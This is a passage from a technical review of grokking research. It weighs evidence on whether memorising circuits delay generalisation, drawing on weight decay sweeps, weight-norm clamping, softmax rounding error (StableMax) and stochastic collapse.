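This order of events contradicts the strict claim, because the general circuit formed while the network still contained its memorising parts. A weaker version could still be true, in which the general circuit might have needed the stored answers to weaken gradually. Excluded loss was already rising during circuit formation, so the stored answers were losing influence as the general circuit grew, and the memorising circuit was no longer at full strength by step 9,400.

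The takeover claim fits the evidence better. Restricted loss approximates the test of removing the memorising weights before accuracy rises, although it deletes waves from the output and leaves the weights unchanged. It began to fall while the loss on unseen sums was still flat, so the deleted waves had been masking progress.

Restricted loss continued to fall during cleanup, so the general circuit was still improving when accuracy jumped, and removal of the stored answers may not account for the whole jump. Excluded loss had also levelled off by then. The evidence that the network shed memorising parts during cleanup comes instead from its weights. The sum of the squared weights dropped sharply, and the remaining weight became concentrated in a few frequencies.

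The order of the phases also doesn't establish the cause, because three explanations would produce the same order. The stored answers might have had to shrink before the general circuit could control the output. The growing general circuit might equally have made them shrink, as happens in the model by Gning and Dohmatob, or weight decay might have caused both the shrinking and the growth.

### The same measures on permutations

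In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) repeated the analysis on networks trained to combine two rearrangements of five objects. The 120 possible rearrangements give 14,400 pairs. The networks represented each rearrangement as a matrix and multiplied the matrices. Addition by rotation is a special case of this method, since a rotation can be written as a matrix.

In the network that Chughtai and colleagues studied most closely, memorisation took about 2,000 epochs, or passes through the training set. Circuit formation lasted from epoch 2,200 to epoch 87,000, and cleanup from then until epoch 120,000. As with addition, accuracy on unseen pairs rose only during cleanup. They describe the phases as partially overlapping.

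The general circuit in this network had two components. Around epoch 250, the network learned the first, a single number (1 or −1) that indicates whether a rearrangement takes an even or an odd number of swaps. It did not learn the second, a 4 × 4 matrix that identifies each rearrangement completely, until around epoch 50,000.

The even-or-odd component is strong evidence against the strict claim because it formed while the network was still memorising. It follows a rule that holds for every unseen pair, although the rule only narrows 120 possible answers to 60. The component remained useful after training, since deleting it from the finished network's scores raised the loss from about 0.000002 to 0.0006. This partly supports Pope, who expected partial rules to appear early, over Shah, who doubted that such tasks had useful intermediate circuits. It does not support the reuse claim, because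 nothing indicates that the network made this component out of stored answers.

### Measures that require a known answer

Researchers can compute restricted and excluded loss only once they know the general circuit. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of mechanistic interpretability, notes that researchers typically derive such measures from the completed mechanism and then apply them to copies of the network saved earlier in training. Nanda and colleagues could not have computed restricted loss at step 2,000 of a new run, because they would not yet have known which five frequencies to keep. They also point out that their measures cannot predict when accuracy will jump.

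If a network briefly built a circuit for addition at frequency 20 and then abandoned it for the final five frequencies, excluded loss would count that circuit as memorisation, even though it computed the right rule. Across 50 runs of the permutation task, Chughtai and colleagues found that networks learned different sets of matrices, and sometimes a different number of them. One run generalised in two stages, with a second kind of matrix appearing around epoch 100,000, after the first jump in accuracy.

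The measures also depend on an assumption about memorisation. Chughtai and colleagues state that restricted loss isolates the general circuit only if the memorising circuit isn't concentrated in the same part of the network's internal activity. That assumption is reasonable for isolated stored answers, because they spread over all the waves. It is less safe for a crude rule that is right on many inputs, because such a rule has its own pattern and might share waves with the general circuit.

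### Sparse and dense subnetworks

Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla (2023), in *A Tale of Two Circuits*, separated the circuits without knowing the algorithm in advance. They trained a network on sparse parity, a task in which it received strings of 40 values, each 1 or −1, and had to output the product of three of them. The inputs did not indicate which of the 9,880 possible sets of three positions mattered. The network had one hidden layer of 1,000 neurons and trained on 1,000 strings.

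To find the neurons that controlled the output, Merrill and colleagues deleted neurons in order of the size of their incoming weights, smallest first, for as long as every prediction stayed the same. While the network was memorising, this left a dense subnetwork. When accuracy on unseen strings jumped, the number of neurons needed fell by orders of magnitude, and in five runs it ended at six or eight. Eight neurons are enough because three values of 1 or −1 have eight combinations, and a separate neuron can detect each one. They also give a construction with six. They take these sizes as a hint about the algorithm, but they did not work out the algorithm from the weights.

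They then traced the surviving neurons back through training. Until slightly before the jump, the average norm of the neurons that would form the sparse subnetwork stayed close to that of the other neurons. After that, their norm grew rapidly while that of the others slowly decayed. Plots of single neurons show that the ones most active during memorisation grew slightly and then died out, whereas those that later formed the sparse subnetwork had been inactive. From the jump onwards, the sparse subnetwork alone could reproduce the full network's predictions on unseen strings.

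In this network, the general circuit took over because its neurons grew strong, which happened at about the time accuracy rose. There was therefore no long period, of the kind the takeover claim would suggest, in which stored answers masked an already powerful general circuit. The result also counts against the reuse claim, at least at the level of whole neurons, because the general circuit mostly used neurons that had played little part in memorisation.

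Merrill and colleagues caution against taking the word "memorisation" too literally. On modular addition, their transformer got some unseen sums right well before it generalised fully. Its accuracy matched the share of unseen sums that appeared in the training set with the two numbers swapped. Swapping the numbers doesn't work for division, and accuracy there stayed near zero until the network generalised. The early circuit for addition was still shallow, but it already encoded the general fact that the order of the numbers doesn't matter.

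### Slow progress without memorisation

A neuron's weights can turn towards the three relevant positions before their overall size increases, so early changes may not show up in the neuron's norm. In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) detected such changes on sparse parity by tracking the largest movement of any single weight from its starting value. This figure rose steadily while loss and accuracy were flat, and it behaved differently in a network trained on noise.

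In most of these experiments, the network received new random strings at every step, so it had no fixed training set to memorise. Accuracy still stayed near chance for a long time and then rose quickly. This pattern therefore does not require a shallow circuit that delays learning.

Barak and colleagues analyse a simplified network that makes the reason clear. Suppose the input consists of three blocks of 100 values, and the label is the product of one value from each block. The network multiplies three weighted sums, one for each block, and all its weights start at 1. Averaged over all inputs, the slope is zero for every irrelevant weight. Each relevant weight w grows at a rate equal to the product of the other two relevant weights, which gives

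dw/dt = w², and so w = 1/(1 − t).

The relevant weights grow without limit as t approaches 1. But the other 99 values in each block add a random term with a standard deviation of about 10, and accuracy cannot rise much until w is comparable with it:

| Time t | Relevant weight w | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 50.2% |
| 0.8 | 5 | 53% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 66% |
| 0.95 | 20 | 94% |

These accuracies are calculated from the equations for blocks of this size. By the halfway point, every relevant weight has doubled, but accuracy has hardly changed. Barak and colleagues prove more generally that with three or more blocks, as the blocks get larger, the network's error is at least 49 per cent for nearly all of its training time.

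If training were a random search for the right positions, it would sometimes succeed almost at once, but none of a million runs did. The time to success depended mainly on the starting weights and much less on which examples the network received. This is evidence against Shah's original suggestion that training drifts aimlessly.

When Barak and colleagues reused a small training set and added weight decay, the network memorised first and generalised later. Memorisation made performance on the training set improve before performance on unseen inputs, but generalisation would have taken time anyway because the relevant weights grow slowly. The length of the delay is therefore a poor measure of how much memorisation delays generalisation.

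### Cleanup or alignment

Later work casts doubt on whether the last phase mainly removes stored answers. In *ExPLAIND*, Eichin, Du and colleagues (2026) retrained a transformer on addition modulo 113 and divided each prediction into contributions from individual weights, training examples and training steps, plus a separate one from weight decay. These contributions add up to the network's output. The transformer fitted nearly all its training sums by about step 800 and got every unseen sum right at step 1,939.

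The output layer had the most influence during memorisation. The middle layers (the attention layer and the one after it) gained influence later. Cyclic patterns emerged around steps 450 to 500, before the network had finished fitting the training sums. In the final phase, the input and output layers adjusted to the representation the middle layers had already built, a process Eichin and colleagues call alignment.

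Researchers tested the importance of the middle layers by moving them from the finished network into a new one with random weights everywhere else. The new network generalised within 200 steps and skipped the memorisation phase. Moving only the attention layer had the same effect. Middle layers taken from step 1,539, before the original network had fully generalised, also worked, though the final accuracy was slightly lower. A network that starts with these middle layers therefore doesn't have to memorise before it can generalise.

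Alignment is another possible explanation for the poor accuracy before the jump. The middle layers might already compute something useful that the outer layers cannot yet read, in which case deleting the stored answers would not be enough. Eichin and colleagues also put the finished outer layers into half-trained networks, and the predictions improved. But unlike the earlier outer layers, the finished ones fit the circular representation, and they have probably lost many stored answers too, so the swap can't distinguish alignment from cleanup. Eichin and colleagues say their framework is not designed to give causal explanations.

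### Gradual or sudden change

Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking: From Abstraction to Intelligence*, disagree that networks make steady hidden progress. They trained a 48-layer transformer on four operations modulo 97 and examined it at steps 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000. To find the influential attention heads, they replaced a head's activity on one problem with its activity on another and measured how far the answer shifted.

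At step 1,000, when the network was memorising, influential attention heads were scattered through all 48 layers. By step 100,000 they were concentrated in the early and late layers, and skipping the heads in layers 16 to 31 had almost no effect on accuracy. Zhang and colleagues also estimated the complexity of the weights by rounding each one to one of four levels and looking for simple patterns in small blocks. This estimate stayed high until step 1,000, then dropped sharply by step 10,000. They conclude that generalisation emerges when the network reaches a critical state, rather than building up incrementally.

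The snapshots of the attention heads are too far apart to support that conclusion. The whole phase of circuit formation that Nanda and colleagues describe, from step 1,400 to step 9,400, would fit between the second and third snapshots. Zhang and colleagues also report that the internal structure kept changing while training and test accuracy were constant, and that complexity declined continuously, which seems like gradual progress. The drop in complexity doesn't show which circuit changed, because it could come from stored answers disappearing, from a regular structure forming, or from both.

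Their paper also includes a simplified model that reproduces delayed generalisation. At every step the model deletes all waves below a threshold, so it removes weak memorising components by design. They present the model as a hypothesis about ordinary training, and it is not independent evidence that networks need this removal.

### A race between two timescales

If the general circuit forms beside the stored answers, grokking might simply be what happens when memorisation finishes first. Song and Ye (*How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, 2026) tested this by timing each process separately. They trained two-layer transformers of many sizes on half of the division table for various primes, and counted the epochs until a network got 99 per cent of the unseen entries right. To time memorisation, they gave a network of the same size an equally large set of random answers and counted the epochs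 until it had fitted 99 per cent of them.

Larger networks memorise much faster. Song and Ye estimate that their networks can store about 0.785 bits per weight. The training half of the table for the prime 113 holds about 43,000 bits if each answer has to be stored separately, which would take roughly 55,000 weights. According to their fitted formula, a network with twice that many weights needs about 3,100 epochs to memorise the random answers, while one with ten times that many needs about 37. Generalising time also falls as networks grow, but less steeply.

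Small networks therefore generalised before they could memorise, and they showed no delay, even when they had enough capacity to store the whole training set. Larger networks memorised first and generalised later. The size at which memorising and generalising took equally long correlated with the size at which all ten runs showed a delay, but the two sizes differed by a consistent amount. Song and Ye extrapolated the fitted curves and predicted that for primes above about 168, no size of network would show a delay in every run. This held at 197 and 199 for all the sizes they tried.

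These results are evidence against the view that a network must memorise before it can learn the rule. They are weaker evidence about what happens after it has memorised. A delay occurs only when memorisation finishes first, so we should expect some agreement between the two times and the start of grokking. The less obvious finding is that the time a network needs to fit random answers is a useful guide to how quickly it will memorise answers that follow a rule.

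Song and Ye acknowledge that the generalising time was measured in networks that may also have been memorising. If stored answers slow the general circuit down, the measured time already includes that delay. The curves could then look the same whether the two processes are independent or memorising slows generalising.

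## Experiments that vary weight decay and weight size

Experimenters can test whether generalisation depends on weight decay by making decay stronger or weaker, switching it off partway through training, or holding the weights at a chosen size. These tests provide less evidence about why, because decay acts on both circuits at once.

Most of these experiments use AdamW, an optimiser that divides each weight's gradient by that gradient's recent size, so weights with tiny gradients can still change substantially in one step. AdamW applies weight decay separately, without this division.

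### Stronger and weaker decay

Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking*, trained one-layer transformers on half of the addition table modulo 97. They tried eight strengths of weight decay, with ten runs at each, and counted a run as generalising when it got 99 per cent of the unseen sums right.

| Weight decay λ | Runs that generalised | Average step of generalisation | Squared weight norm on fitting the training sums | Squared weight norm later |
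|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0 of 10 | – | 14,808 | 15,060 |
| 0.01 | 0 of 10 | – | 14,686 | 11,877 |
| 0.1 | 10 of 10 | 12,700 | 13,419 | 1,942 |
| 0.3 | 10 of 10 | 4,900 | 10,272 | 970 |
| 0.5 | 10 of 10 | 3,150 | 6,225 | 568 |
| 1.0 | 10 of 10 | 2,100 | 2,648 | 266 |
| 2.0 | 3 of 10 | 43,667 | 599 | 602 |
| 5.0 | 0 of 10 | – | – | 232 |

Raising the weight decay from 0.1 to 1.0 made generalisation about six times faster. The delay between fitting the training sums and generalising fell more, from about 12,000 steps to about 1,000. This is close to what the models of drift predict, which is that the delay is inversely proportional to the weight decay. *Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock* (Kim, 2026) derives the same relationship for linear models. The squared weight norm fell by a factor of seven to eleven in the settings where every run generalised. Unlike the faint feature in Gning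 and Dohmatob's model, the general solution on this task therefore needs much smaller weights than the memorised one, as the theory of circuit efficiency assumes.

The weights shrank more slowly than they would have under decay alone. With a learning rate of 0.001 and a decay of 1, decay reduces every weight by 0.1 per cent per step, so the squared norm should fall by about 0.2 per cent. Truong and colleagues measured 0.14 per cent. They compared this with 0.1 per cent and concluded that AdamW speeds up the shrinkage, but 0.1 per cent is the rate for the weights, not for their squared norm. The slower shrinkage fits Boursier and colleagues' theory, since the loss gradient counteracts any shrinkage that would make the answers to the training sums worse.

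The failures at weak decay are less informative than they look, because Truong and colleagues stopped those runs after 15,000 steps. If the delay is inversely proportional to decay, a network with a decay of 0.01 should need about 120,000 steps, so a 15,000-step run would fail even if the network was on its way to generalising.

Manir and Rupa (2026), in *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking*, ran the same task for up to 400,000 steps, with a fifth of the table for training and three runs per setting. They trained one of their networks, a multilayer perceptron (MLP, a stack of layers without attention), by gradient descent with momentum instead of AdamW. Its average delay was about 25,000 steps at a weight decay of 0.001, 45,000 at 0.0005 and 220,000 at 0.0001. The delay multiplied by the decay is between 22 and 25 in each case. If that product stays roughly constant, the delay at 0.00005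 should be about 450,000 steps, slightly over the limit, and one of the three runs did generalise after 388,000. At 0.00001, the delay should be more than two million steps, and no run generalised. These failures, too, are consistent with training that is slow but would eventually succeed.

Without decay, the predicted delay is infinite, but experiments have given mixed results. In *The Geometry of Multi-Task Grokking* (2026), one network learned addition and multiplication together. It generalised on both after about 13,000 steps at a decay of 1.0 and about 98,000 at 0.1, but never without decay. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) reports that none of five networks adding modulo 31 generalised without decay within 15,000 passes through the data, while every run with some decay, up to 0.003, did. But in *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026), which trained a network with only 12,000 weights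 on 80 per cent of the table for addition modulo 10, 20 per cent of the runs generalised without decay and 90 per cent did with a decay of 0.1. That split left only 20 sums for testing.

Too much decay also prevents generalisation, by shrinking the weights so much that the network can't learn even the training data. At twice the best decay setting for Manir and Rupa's MLP, the network could no longer fit the training sums. When Truong and colleagues replaced AdamW with plain gradient descent at a decay of 1, the weights shrank almost to zero before the network had memorised anything. We therefore can't learn anything about shallow circuits from these failures.

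How much decay is too much also depends on the network. At a decay of 5.0, all ten of Truong and colleagues' transformers failed, while all three of Manir and Rupa's succeeded. Manir and Rupa call 5.0 the best setting for their transformer because those three runs had an average delay of 24,000 steps. When they repeated it with five runs, the average was 50,800 steps, the same as in five earlier runs at 1.0. In their data, then, raising decay from 0.1 to 0.5 had a large benefit, and raising it further had no clear benefit.

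### Switching decay off after memorisation

A sweep over weight decay changes the decay from the first step, so it also changes how the network memorises. To separate the two stages, Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay*, waited until a transformer had fitted 99 per cent of its training sums before intervening. They trained on 40 per cent of the sums modulo 97, with full-batch updates, a weight decay of 1.0 and three runs per condition. They also treated the weights as one long vector and measured the angle between its current direction and its direction at the intervention.

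| Change once the network had fitted the training sums | Runs that generalised | Angle reached |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 of 3 | about 75° to 80° |
| Shrink every weight by 10 per cent, once | 3 of 3 | about 75° to 80° |
| Switch off weight decay | 0 of 3 | about 10° |
| Freeze the weight norm | 0 of 3 | about 13° |

The unchanged networks generalised after 2,000 to 4,000 steps. The networks without decay and those with a frozen norm were still near chance on unseen sums at 30,000 steps. In this set-up, then, the networks needed decay after memorisation to generalise within that time. That agrees with Pope's idea that something must act on the network once it has memorised. But the experiment had only three runs per condition, all on one task at one setting, and the paper is an unreviewed preprint.

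Truong and colleagues treat the frozen norm as a separate demonstration that the weights must shrink. It is less separate than it seems. To freeze the norm, they multiplied all the weights after each step by whatever common factor restored the old norm. Weight decay also multiplies all the weights by a common factor, so the freezing cancels it. If u is the optimiser's update and c the restoring factor, the new weights are

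c[(1 − ηλ)w − ηu] = c(1 − ηλ)[w − ηu/(1 − ηλ)].

The factor outside the bracket affects only the norm, which freezing holds constant anyway. The rest of the update is a step without decay and with a learning rate 0.1 per cent higher. Decay therefore had no real effect in either failing condition, and the two conditions differed only in whether the norm could grow.

The single 10 per cent shrink changed the delay by a median of 80 steps, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 353 steps shorter to 419 steps longer. Truong and colleagues predict the delay from how long the squared norm takes to fall to a critical value. After calibrating their formula at one setting, they used it to predict 26 other runs whose delays differed by a factor of up to 41, with an average error of 17.7 per cent. The formula predicts that the shrink would save about 420 steps, which is just outside the interval.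 They conclude that the weights have to change direction as well as size, and that this takes time.

Shrinking the weights doesn't test the speed claim, however, because multiplying every weight by 0.9 keeps the memorising and general weights in the same proportion and so doesn't remove the shallow circuit. It might also hardly change the answers, because this transformer used LayerNorm, which rescales a layer's activity to a standard size and so cancels most changes in the size of the weights before it.

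Removing decay after the network has generalised does much less damage. *The Lifecycle of the Spectral Edge* (2026) reports that doing so lowered accuracy by only 0.009 on a Dyck task, in which the network has to keep track of nested brackets. The paper concludes that decay compresses the finished solution but does not cause generalisation. The claim about compression is reasonable, but the claim about cause doesn't follow, because an intervention made after generalisation cannot show what caused it.

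### Holding the weight norm fixed

Networks often generalise at a similar weight norm even when their delays differ greatly. Manir and Rupa compared five networks of the same width whose delays ranged from 12,000 to 180,000 steps. The typical size of a weight when the network generalised was about 0.022 in all of them, give or take 15 per cent. This could mean that the weights have to shrink to a critical norm before a network can generalise, or just that weight decay has usually shrunk them that far by the time it does.

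Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, a preprint that shares three authors with the decay-removal study. They first trained an MLP on addition modulo 59 without constraining its weight norm, and it generalised at a norm of about 54.6. They then repeated the training but, from a point after memorisation, rescaled the weights at every step to hold the norm at a chosen multiple of that value. They did the same with a small attention network without LayerNorm. The table gives the median number of steps to generalise, from 16 runs per cell.

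| Held norm, relative to the usual norm at generalisation | MLP | Attention network |
|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 1,492 | 718 |
| 1.00 | 4,077 | 6,608 |
| 1.15 | 13,426 | 73,966 |
| 1.20 | – | 99,920 |
| 1.30 | 27,925 | – |

The networks generalised at every norm in the table, so they do not have to reach a particular norm. But over most of the range, raising the norm by 10 per cent roughly doubled the time the MLP took to generalise and multiplied the attention network's time by almost five. No MLP with its norm held at 1.30 generalised within 20,000 steps, and in an earlier report the group took this as proof that a high norm prevents generalisation. However, most of those runs generalised by 30,000 steps.

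The typical weight norm at generalisation was also lower with stronger decay. It was about 49 at a decay of 3, 55 at 1 and 63 at 0.3, which weighs against a fixed threshold. *Grokking Can Be Steered* looked for a threshold in only the part of the weight norm that does not affect the training answers. Decay lowered this part, but no common cut-off early in training separated the networks that later generalised from those that did not.

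The algebra for the frozen norm applies here too. Rescaling the weights at every step cancels weight decay, so these networks generalised while decay had no real effect. Truong, Doan and colleagues don't draw this conclusion, but it follows from their procedure. This finding counts against any version of the hypothesis in which decay, or a fall in the overall weight norm, is necessary. It doesn't rule out the takeover claim, because strength can move from the memorising circuit to the general one while the total norm stays fixed. A fixed norm should encourage this shift, because the network can no longer lower its loss by enlarging all its weights. It has to get larger logits from the same norm, and the more efficient circuit provides them.

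If networks can generalise at a fixed norm, it is odd that none of the three frozen transformers did. Truong and colleagues attribute this to the runs being too short, which is plausible. The transformers' norm was frozen at about 109, 2.3 times the norm of about 48 at which the unfrozen ones generalised. Extending the MLP's trend that far multiplies the time to generalise by about 15,000, from 3,000 steps to more than 40 million. The trend flattens at high norms, so the true figure would be lower, but 30,000 steps could easily be too few.

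LayerNorm complicates this explanation. The frozen transformers used LayerNorm, which the clamping study found weakens the effect of the norm. Holding one group of weights above its usual norm in a network with LayerNorm at most doubled the time to generalise, and a doubling would still have left the frozen transformers plenty of time. The comparison is imperfect, because the clamping study held single groups of weights, while the transformer experiment froze the norm of the whole network at a much higher level. Holding one network at a range of norms up to 2.3 times the usual one would settle the question, but nobody has yet reported doing so.

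In both studies, a single change in the size of the weights had little effect. In the clamping study, rescaling the weights once to between 0.7 and 1.3 times their usual norm and then releasing them changed the time to generalise by a factor of only 1.2. The optimiser soon returned the weights to the size they would have had without the rescaling.

### Lazy and rich training without decay

Several experiments produce delayed generalisation without weight decay or any imposed limit on the weights. In *Grokking Modular Arithmetic*, Gromov (2023) trained two-layer networks on modular arithmetic using plain gradient descent, a squared loss and no regularisation, and the networks still showed delayed generalisation. The squared loss helps to explain this because, as in Gning and Dohmatob's model, it can leave errors for the network to learn from even when every training answer is right.

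In *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2024) propose a more general mechanism that does not need weight decay to end the lazy phase. This is the phase Lyu and colleagues describe, in which the network's features barely change. A small example shows why large starting weights make training lazy. Suppose a network's output is the product of two weights that both start at s, and the output has to rise by 1. Each weight has to grow by about 41 per cent if s = 1, but by only about half a per cent if s = 10. Multiplying the network's output by a large constant has a similar effect, because tiny changes in the weights are then enough to fit the data.

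Kumar and colleagues studied a two-layer network that learned a polynomial by plain gradient descent, without regularisation. The network first fitted the training examples as well as it could with its initial features, which were poorly suited to the polynomial. The small remaining error then slowly changed the features, and predictions on unseen inputs improved much later. The researchers found that three conditions produce this delay: the initial features must match the task poorly, training must start out lazy, and there must be enough data for the network to generalise eventually but not so much that training and test loss fall together.

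This doesn't fit well with the idea that something has to clear away a shallow circuit. The same weights carry both the early and later solutions, and the training error itself drives the change from one to the other. If anything, this resembles the reuse claim, although the features come from the random starting weights rather than from what the network learned while memorising.

### Rounding error in the softmax

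The logarithmic loss used in most experiments on modular addition never reaches zero in theory, but it can when calculated on a computer. In *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (2025), Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues argue that this is why many networks without regularisation never generalise.

The softmax is the function that turns a network's scores into probabilities. It replaces each score x by e^x and divides by the total. Suppose the right answer to a sum modulo 97 scores m more than each of the 96 wrong ones. Its probability is then

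1/(1 + 96e^(−m)).

Once the network gets every training sum right, it can still lower its loss by scaling up its weights in their current direction. This increases m without changing any answer. Prieto and colleagues call this naïve loss minimisation and find that, after memorisation, the gradient points mostly in that direction.

Rounding then stops learning. In single precision, the usual number format, the next number after 1 is about 1.00000012, so the computer rounds anything between 1 and about 1.00000006 to exactly 1. The sum 1 + 96e^(−m) falls below that limit when m exceeds about 21. The computed probability of the right answer is then exactly 1, and both the loss on that example and the slope that would raise the right answer's score are exactly 0. The true slope is tiny but not zero, and it might still have strengthened the general circuit. When this happens across most of the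 training set, the network has almost nothing left to learn from. Prieto and colleagues call this softmax collapse. Weight decay prevents it by limiting the growth of the weights and therefore of m.

Their remedy, StableMax, replaces e^x with a function that grows far more slowly. The function is x + 1 when x is zero or more, and 1/(1 − x) when x is negative. This is the same as compressing the scores logarithmically before applying the ordinary softmax. The next table compares StableMax with softmax, calculated for 97 possible answers.

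| Score of the right answer and of each wrong answer | Loss with softmax, single precision | Loss with StableMax |
|---|---|---|
| 5 and −5 | 0.0043 | 1.30 |
| 10 and −10 | 0.0000002 | 0.58 |
| 15 and −15 | 0 | 0.32 |
| 100 and −100 | 0 | 0.009 |

With StableMax, the scores would have to reach about 40,000 and −40,000 before rounding erased the loss.

Prieto and colleagues report that avoiding the collapse leads to generalisation on all the common grokking tasks, in both MLPs and transformers, without any regularisation. The weight norm did not drop sharply as it does with weight decay, and they conclude that neither regularisation nor a falling norm is necessary. They also tried a more precise number format, which is a cleaner test than StableMax because it changes only the rounding. In double precision, m can reach about 41 before the loss becomes zero. StableMax also changes the size of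 the loss. At scores of 10 and −10, its loss is almost three million times larger than the softmax loss, so some of its benefit may come from the stronger training signal.

If a change in number format can replace weight decay, then failures without decay are weak evidence for Pope's idea that decay works by disrupting shallow circuits. StableMax and higher precision preserve the error signal so the network can keep learning, without weakening the stored answers or adding noise to them. A network that fails without decay may therefore have failed because of rounding error or too little training time, not because of its stored answers. Gradient noise could still disrupt shallow circuits in such runs.

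Rounding may also explain the failures in the decay-removal experiment. Truong and colleagues put the typical scores in their transformer at around 10,000. With scores that large, gaps of more than 21 are probably common, and rounding could have stopped learning whether they switched off the decay or froze the norm. The clamped networks, at no more than 1.3 times their usual norm, would have been less likely to have this problem. Repeating the frozen runs with StableMax would test this conjecture.

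Two other interventions limit the size of a network's weights or activations and help it to generalise, though neither specifically targets the stored answers. Manir and Rupa describe a method that makes generalisation much faster by removing the part of each gradient that is parallel to the weights, so that a step rotates the weights and barely changes their norm. Truong and colleagues cite an experiment by Yıldırım (2026) in which confining a transformer's internal activations to a sphere made generalisation begin more than 20 times sooner.

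### Other penalties and smaller starting weights

Weight decay favours solutions with a small Euclidean norm, the usual measure of weight size, but other penalties can also induce grokking. In *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters*, Notsawo, Dumas and Rabusseau (2025) used penalties that favour sparse or low-rank weights. The Euclidean norm often rose while the network generalised.

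The two-weight network from the section on models shows how this can happen. Its one training example requires w₁ + 2w₂ = 5, and weight decay brings the weights to (1, 2). Suppose the true rule ignores the first input, so the general solution is (0, 2.5). A penalty on the sum of the weights' absolute values would move the network to (0, 2.5), because that sum falls from 3 to 2.5. The Euclidean norm rises from 2.24 to 2.5 along the same path, so ordinary weight decay would keep the network at (1, 2), where it fits the training example but gets most other inputs wrong.

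Sparse parity is another task on which the general solution need not have smaller weights. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* includes 15 runs on this task with a weight decay of 1. The networks learned the training and unseen strings at the same time, and their squared weight norm ended 1.6 to 2 times as large as when they had fitted the training strings.

Smaller starting weights can shorten the delay or eliminate it. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) compared training and test loss across a range of weight norms. The training loss was low at every norm above a certain level, while the test loss was low only in a middle band. A network that starts inside the band need not have any delay. One that starts with large weights can fit its training examples while its norm is still above the band, and the test loss then stays high until weight decay shrinks the norm into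 the band. As in the theory of Lyu and colleagues, the delay grows with the logarithm of the starting norm, so halving the starting weights should shorten it by about 700 steps at a learning rate of 0.001 and a decay of 1.

The clamping study did not reproduce this benefit. Truong and colleagues started their MLP with a low norm and then let it train freely, but the norm returned to its normal level and the network generalised no sooner than usual. In their networks, the norm rises during memorisation, whatever its starting value, and decay then lowers it. A small start can therefore help only if the weights are still small when the network has finished fitting the training examples. Without decay, the effect of the starting size is less likely to be erased, which may be why starting size matters so much in the account of lazy and rich training.

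### Generalisation lost after millions of steps

Most experiments end soon after the network generalises. Two papers from 2026 followed an MLP for much longer and found that generalisation may not last. *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026) trained the MLP without weight decay. The network memorised the training data, generalised, and later lost much of its accuracy on unseen examples, a change the paper calls anti-grokking. Its weight norm increased throughout training.

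In *Detecting overfitting in Neural Networks during long-horizon grokking using Random Matrix Theory* (2026), the network had not yet generalised at about 100,000 steps, had done so by a million, and had deteriorated by ten million. To look for overfitting, the researchers shuffled the entries of each weight matrix and counted the unusually strong patterns that remained. Shuffling should destroy any real structure, so they treated these patterns as a sign of damage. The first layer had none at a million steps and an average of 7.5 at ten million. In a control run with a weight decay of 0.01, there were two, and accuracy fell much less.

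Late collapse is consistent with the small loss of accuracy on the Dyck task after researchers removed weight decay, because the damage in the MLP took millions of steps to appear. But it means that a network can return to overfitting after the general solution has become dominant, even on the same training data, whereas ungrokking required a smaller training set. Weight decay may therefore help the general circuit become dominant and, separately, slow its later decline, and a network that can generalize without weight decay can still need it to prevent that decline.

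## Experiments that vary random noise and step size

Pope suggested that the randomness of stochastic updates, like weight decay, could break up shallow circuits. Experimenters can remove this randomness with full-batch updates, or increase it by adding noise or taking larger steps.

### Erosion by other examples

On the addition table, training strengthens a stored answer only when its sum is in the minibatch, which happens in about one step in nine. In the other steps, updates for other sums may weaken it.

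Compare this with a circuit that serves nine sums, one in each minibatch, and so gains strength at every step. Suppose that a sum adds 1 unit of strength whenever it appears, and that both circuits lose a fixed percentage of their strength per step. Their strengths then settle at these values:

| Loss per step | Circuit that gains at every step | Stored answer, minibatches | Stored answer, full batch |
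|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 10.7 to 11.6 | 11.1 |
| 10% | 10 | 0.7 to 1.6 | 1.1 |
| 50% | 2 | 0.004 to 1.0 | 0.2 |

With full-batch updates, every sum contributes to every step, but each contribution is only a ninth as large. The stored answer therefore has the same average strength as it does with minibatches, and the other circuit is still nine times as strong. So Pope's argument from frequent reinforcement doesn't depend on minibatches. Minibatches do make the stored answer's strength fluctuate, which matters if it loses much of that strength at each step. If it loses 50 per cent per step, it almost vanishes before its sum appears again.

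The example also assumes that every update weakens the circuit. Weight decay does this, but random noise pushes a weight up as often as down, so noise of a constant size leaves the average weight unchanged. Noise proportional to the weight can shrink a typical weight even while the average grows. Suppose each step multiplies a weight by either 1.21 or 0.81, with equal chances. The average grows by 1 per cent per step, but a typical weight shrinks by about 1 per cent per step, because one rise and one fall together multiply it by 0.98. After 500 steps, a typical weight has fallen to less than 1 per cent of its starting value, while the average over many such weights is about 145 times the starting value because a few have become enormous.

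### Stochastic collapse

In *Stochastic Collapse*, Chen, Kunin and colleagues (2023) show that minibatch noise can act on whole neurons in this way. If all the weights into and out of a neuron are zero, no example produces a gradient for them, so the neuron stays inactive. If two neurons in a layer have identical weights, they receive identical updates and stay identical. Close to either state, the noise is roughly proportional to the distance from it. A single weight that grows at an average rate μ with noise of size ζ still shrinks toward zero if μ is less than ζ²/2. In the example above, μ is 0.01 and ζ is 0.2, so ζ²/2 is 0.02 and the weight collapses.

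Noise can therefore eliminate a neuron that would have helped to lower the training loss. Chen and colleagues analyzed this effect in a two-layer linear network learning from noisy data that contain patterns of different strengths. The network never learns a pattern weaker than ηζ²/2, where η is the learning rate. Fitting the weakest patterns would mostly have meant fitting errors in the training data, so ignoring them improved predictions on unseen inputs. This is close to Pope's idea, since a stored answer is a pattern that only one example supports.

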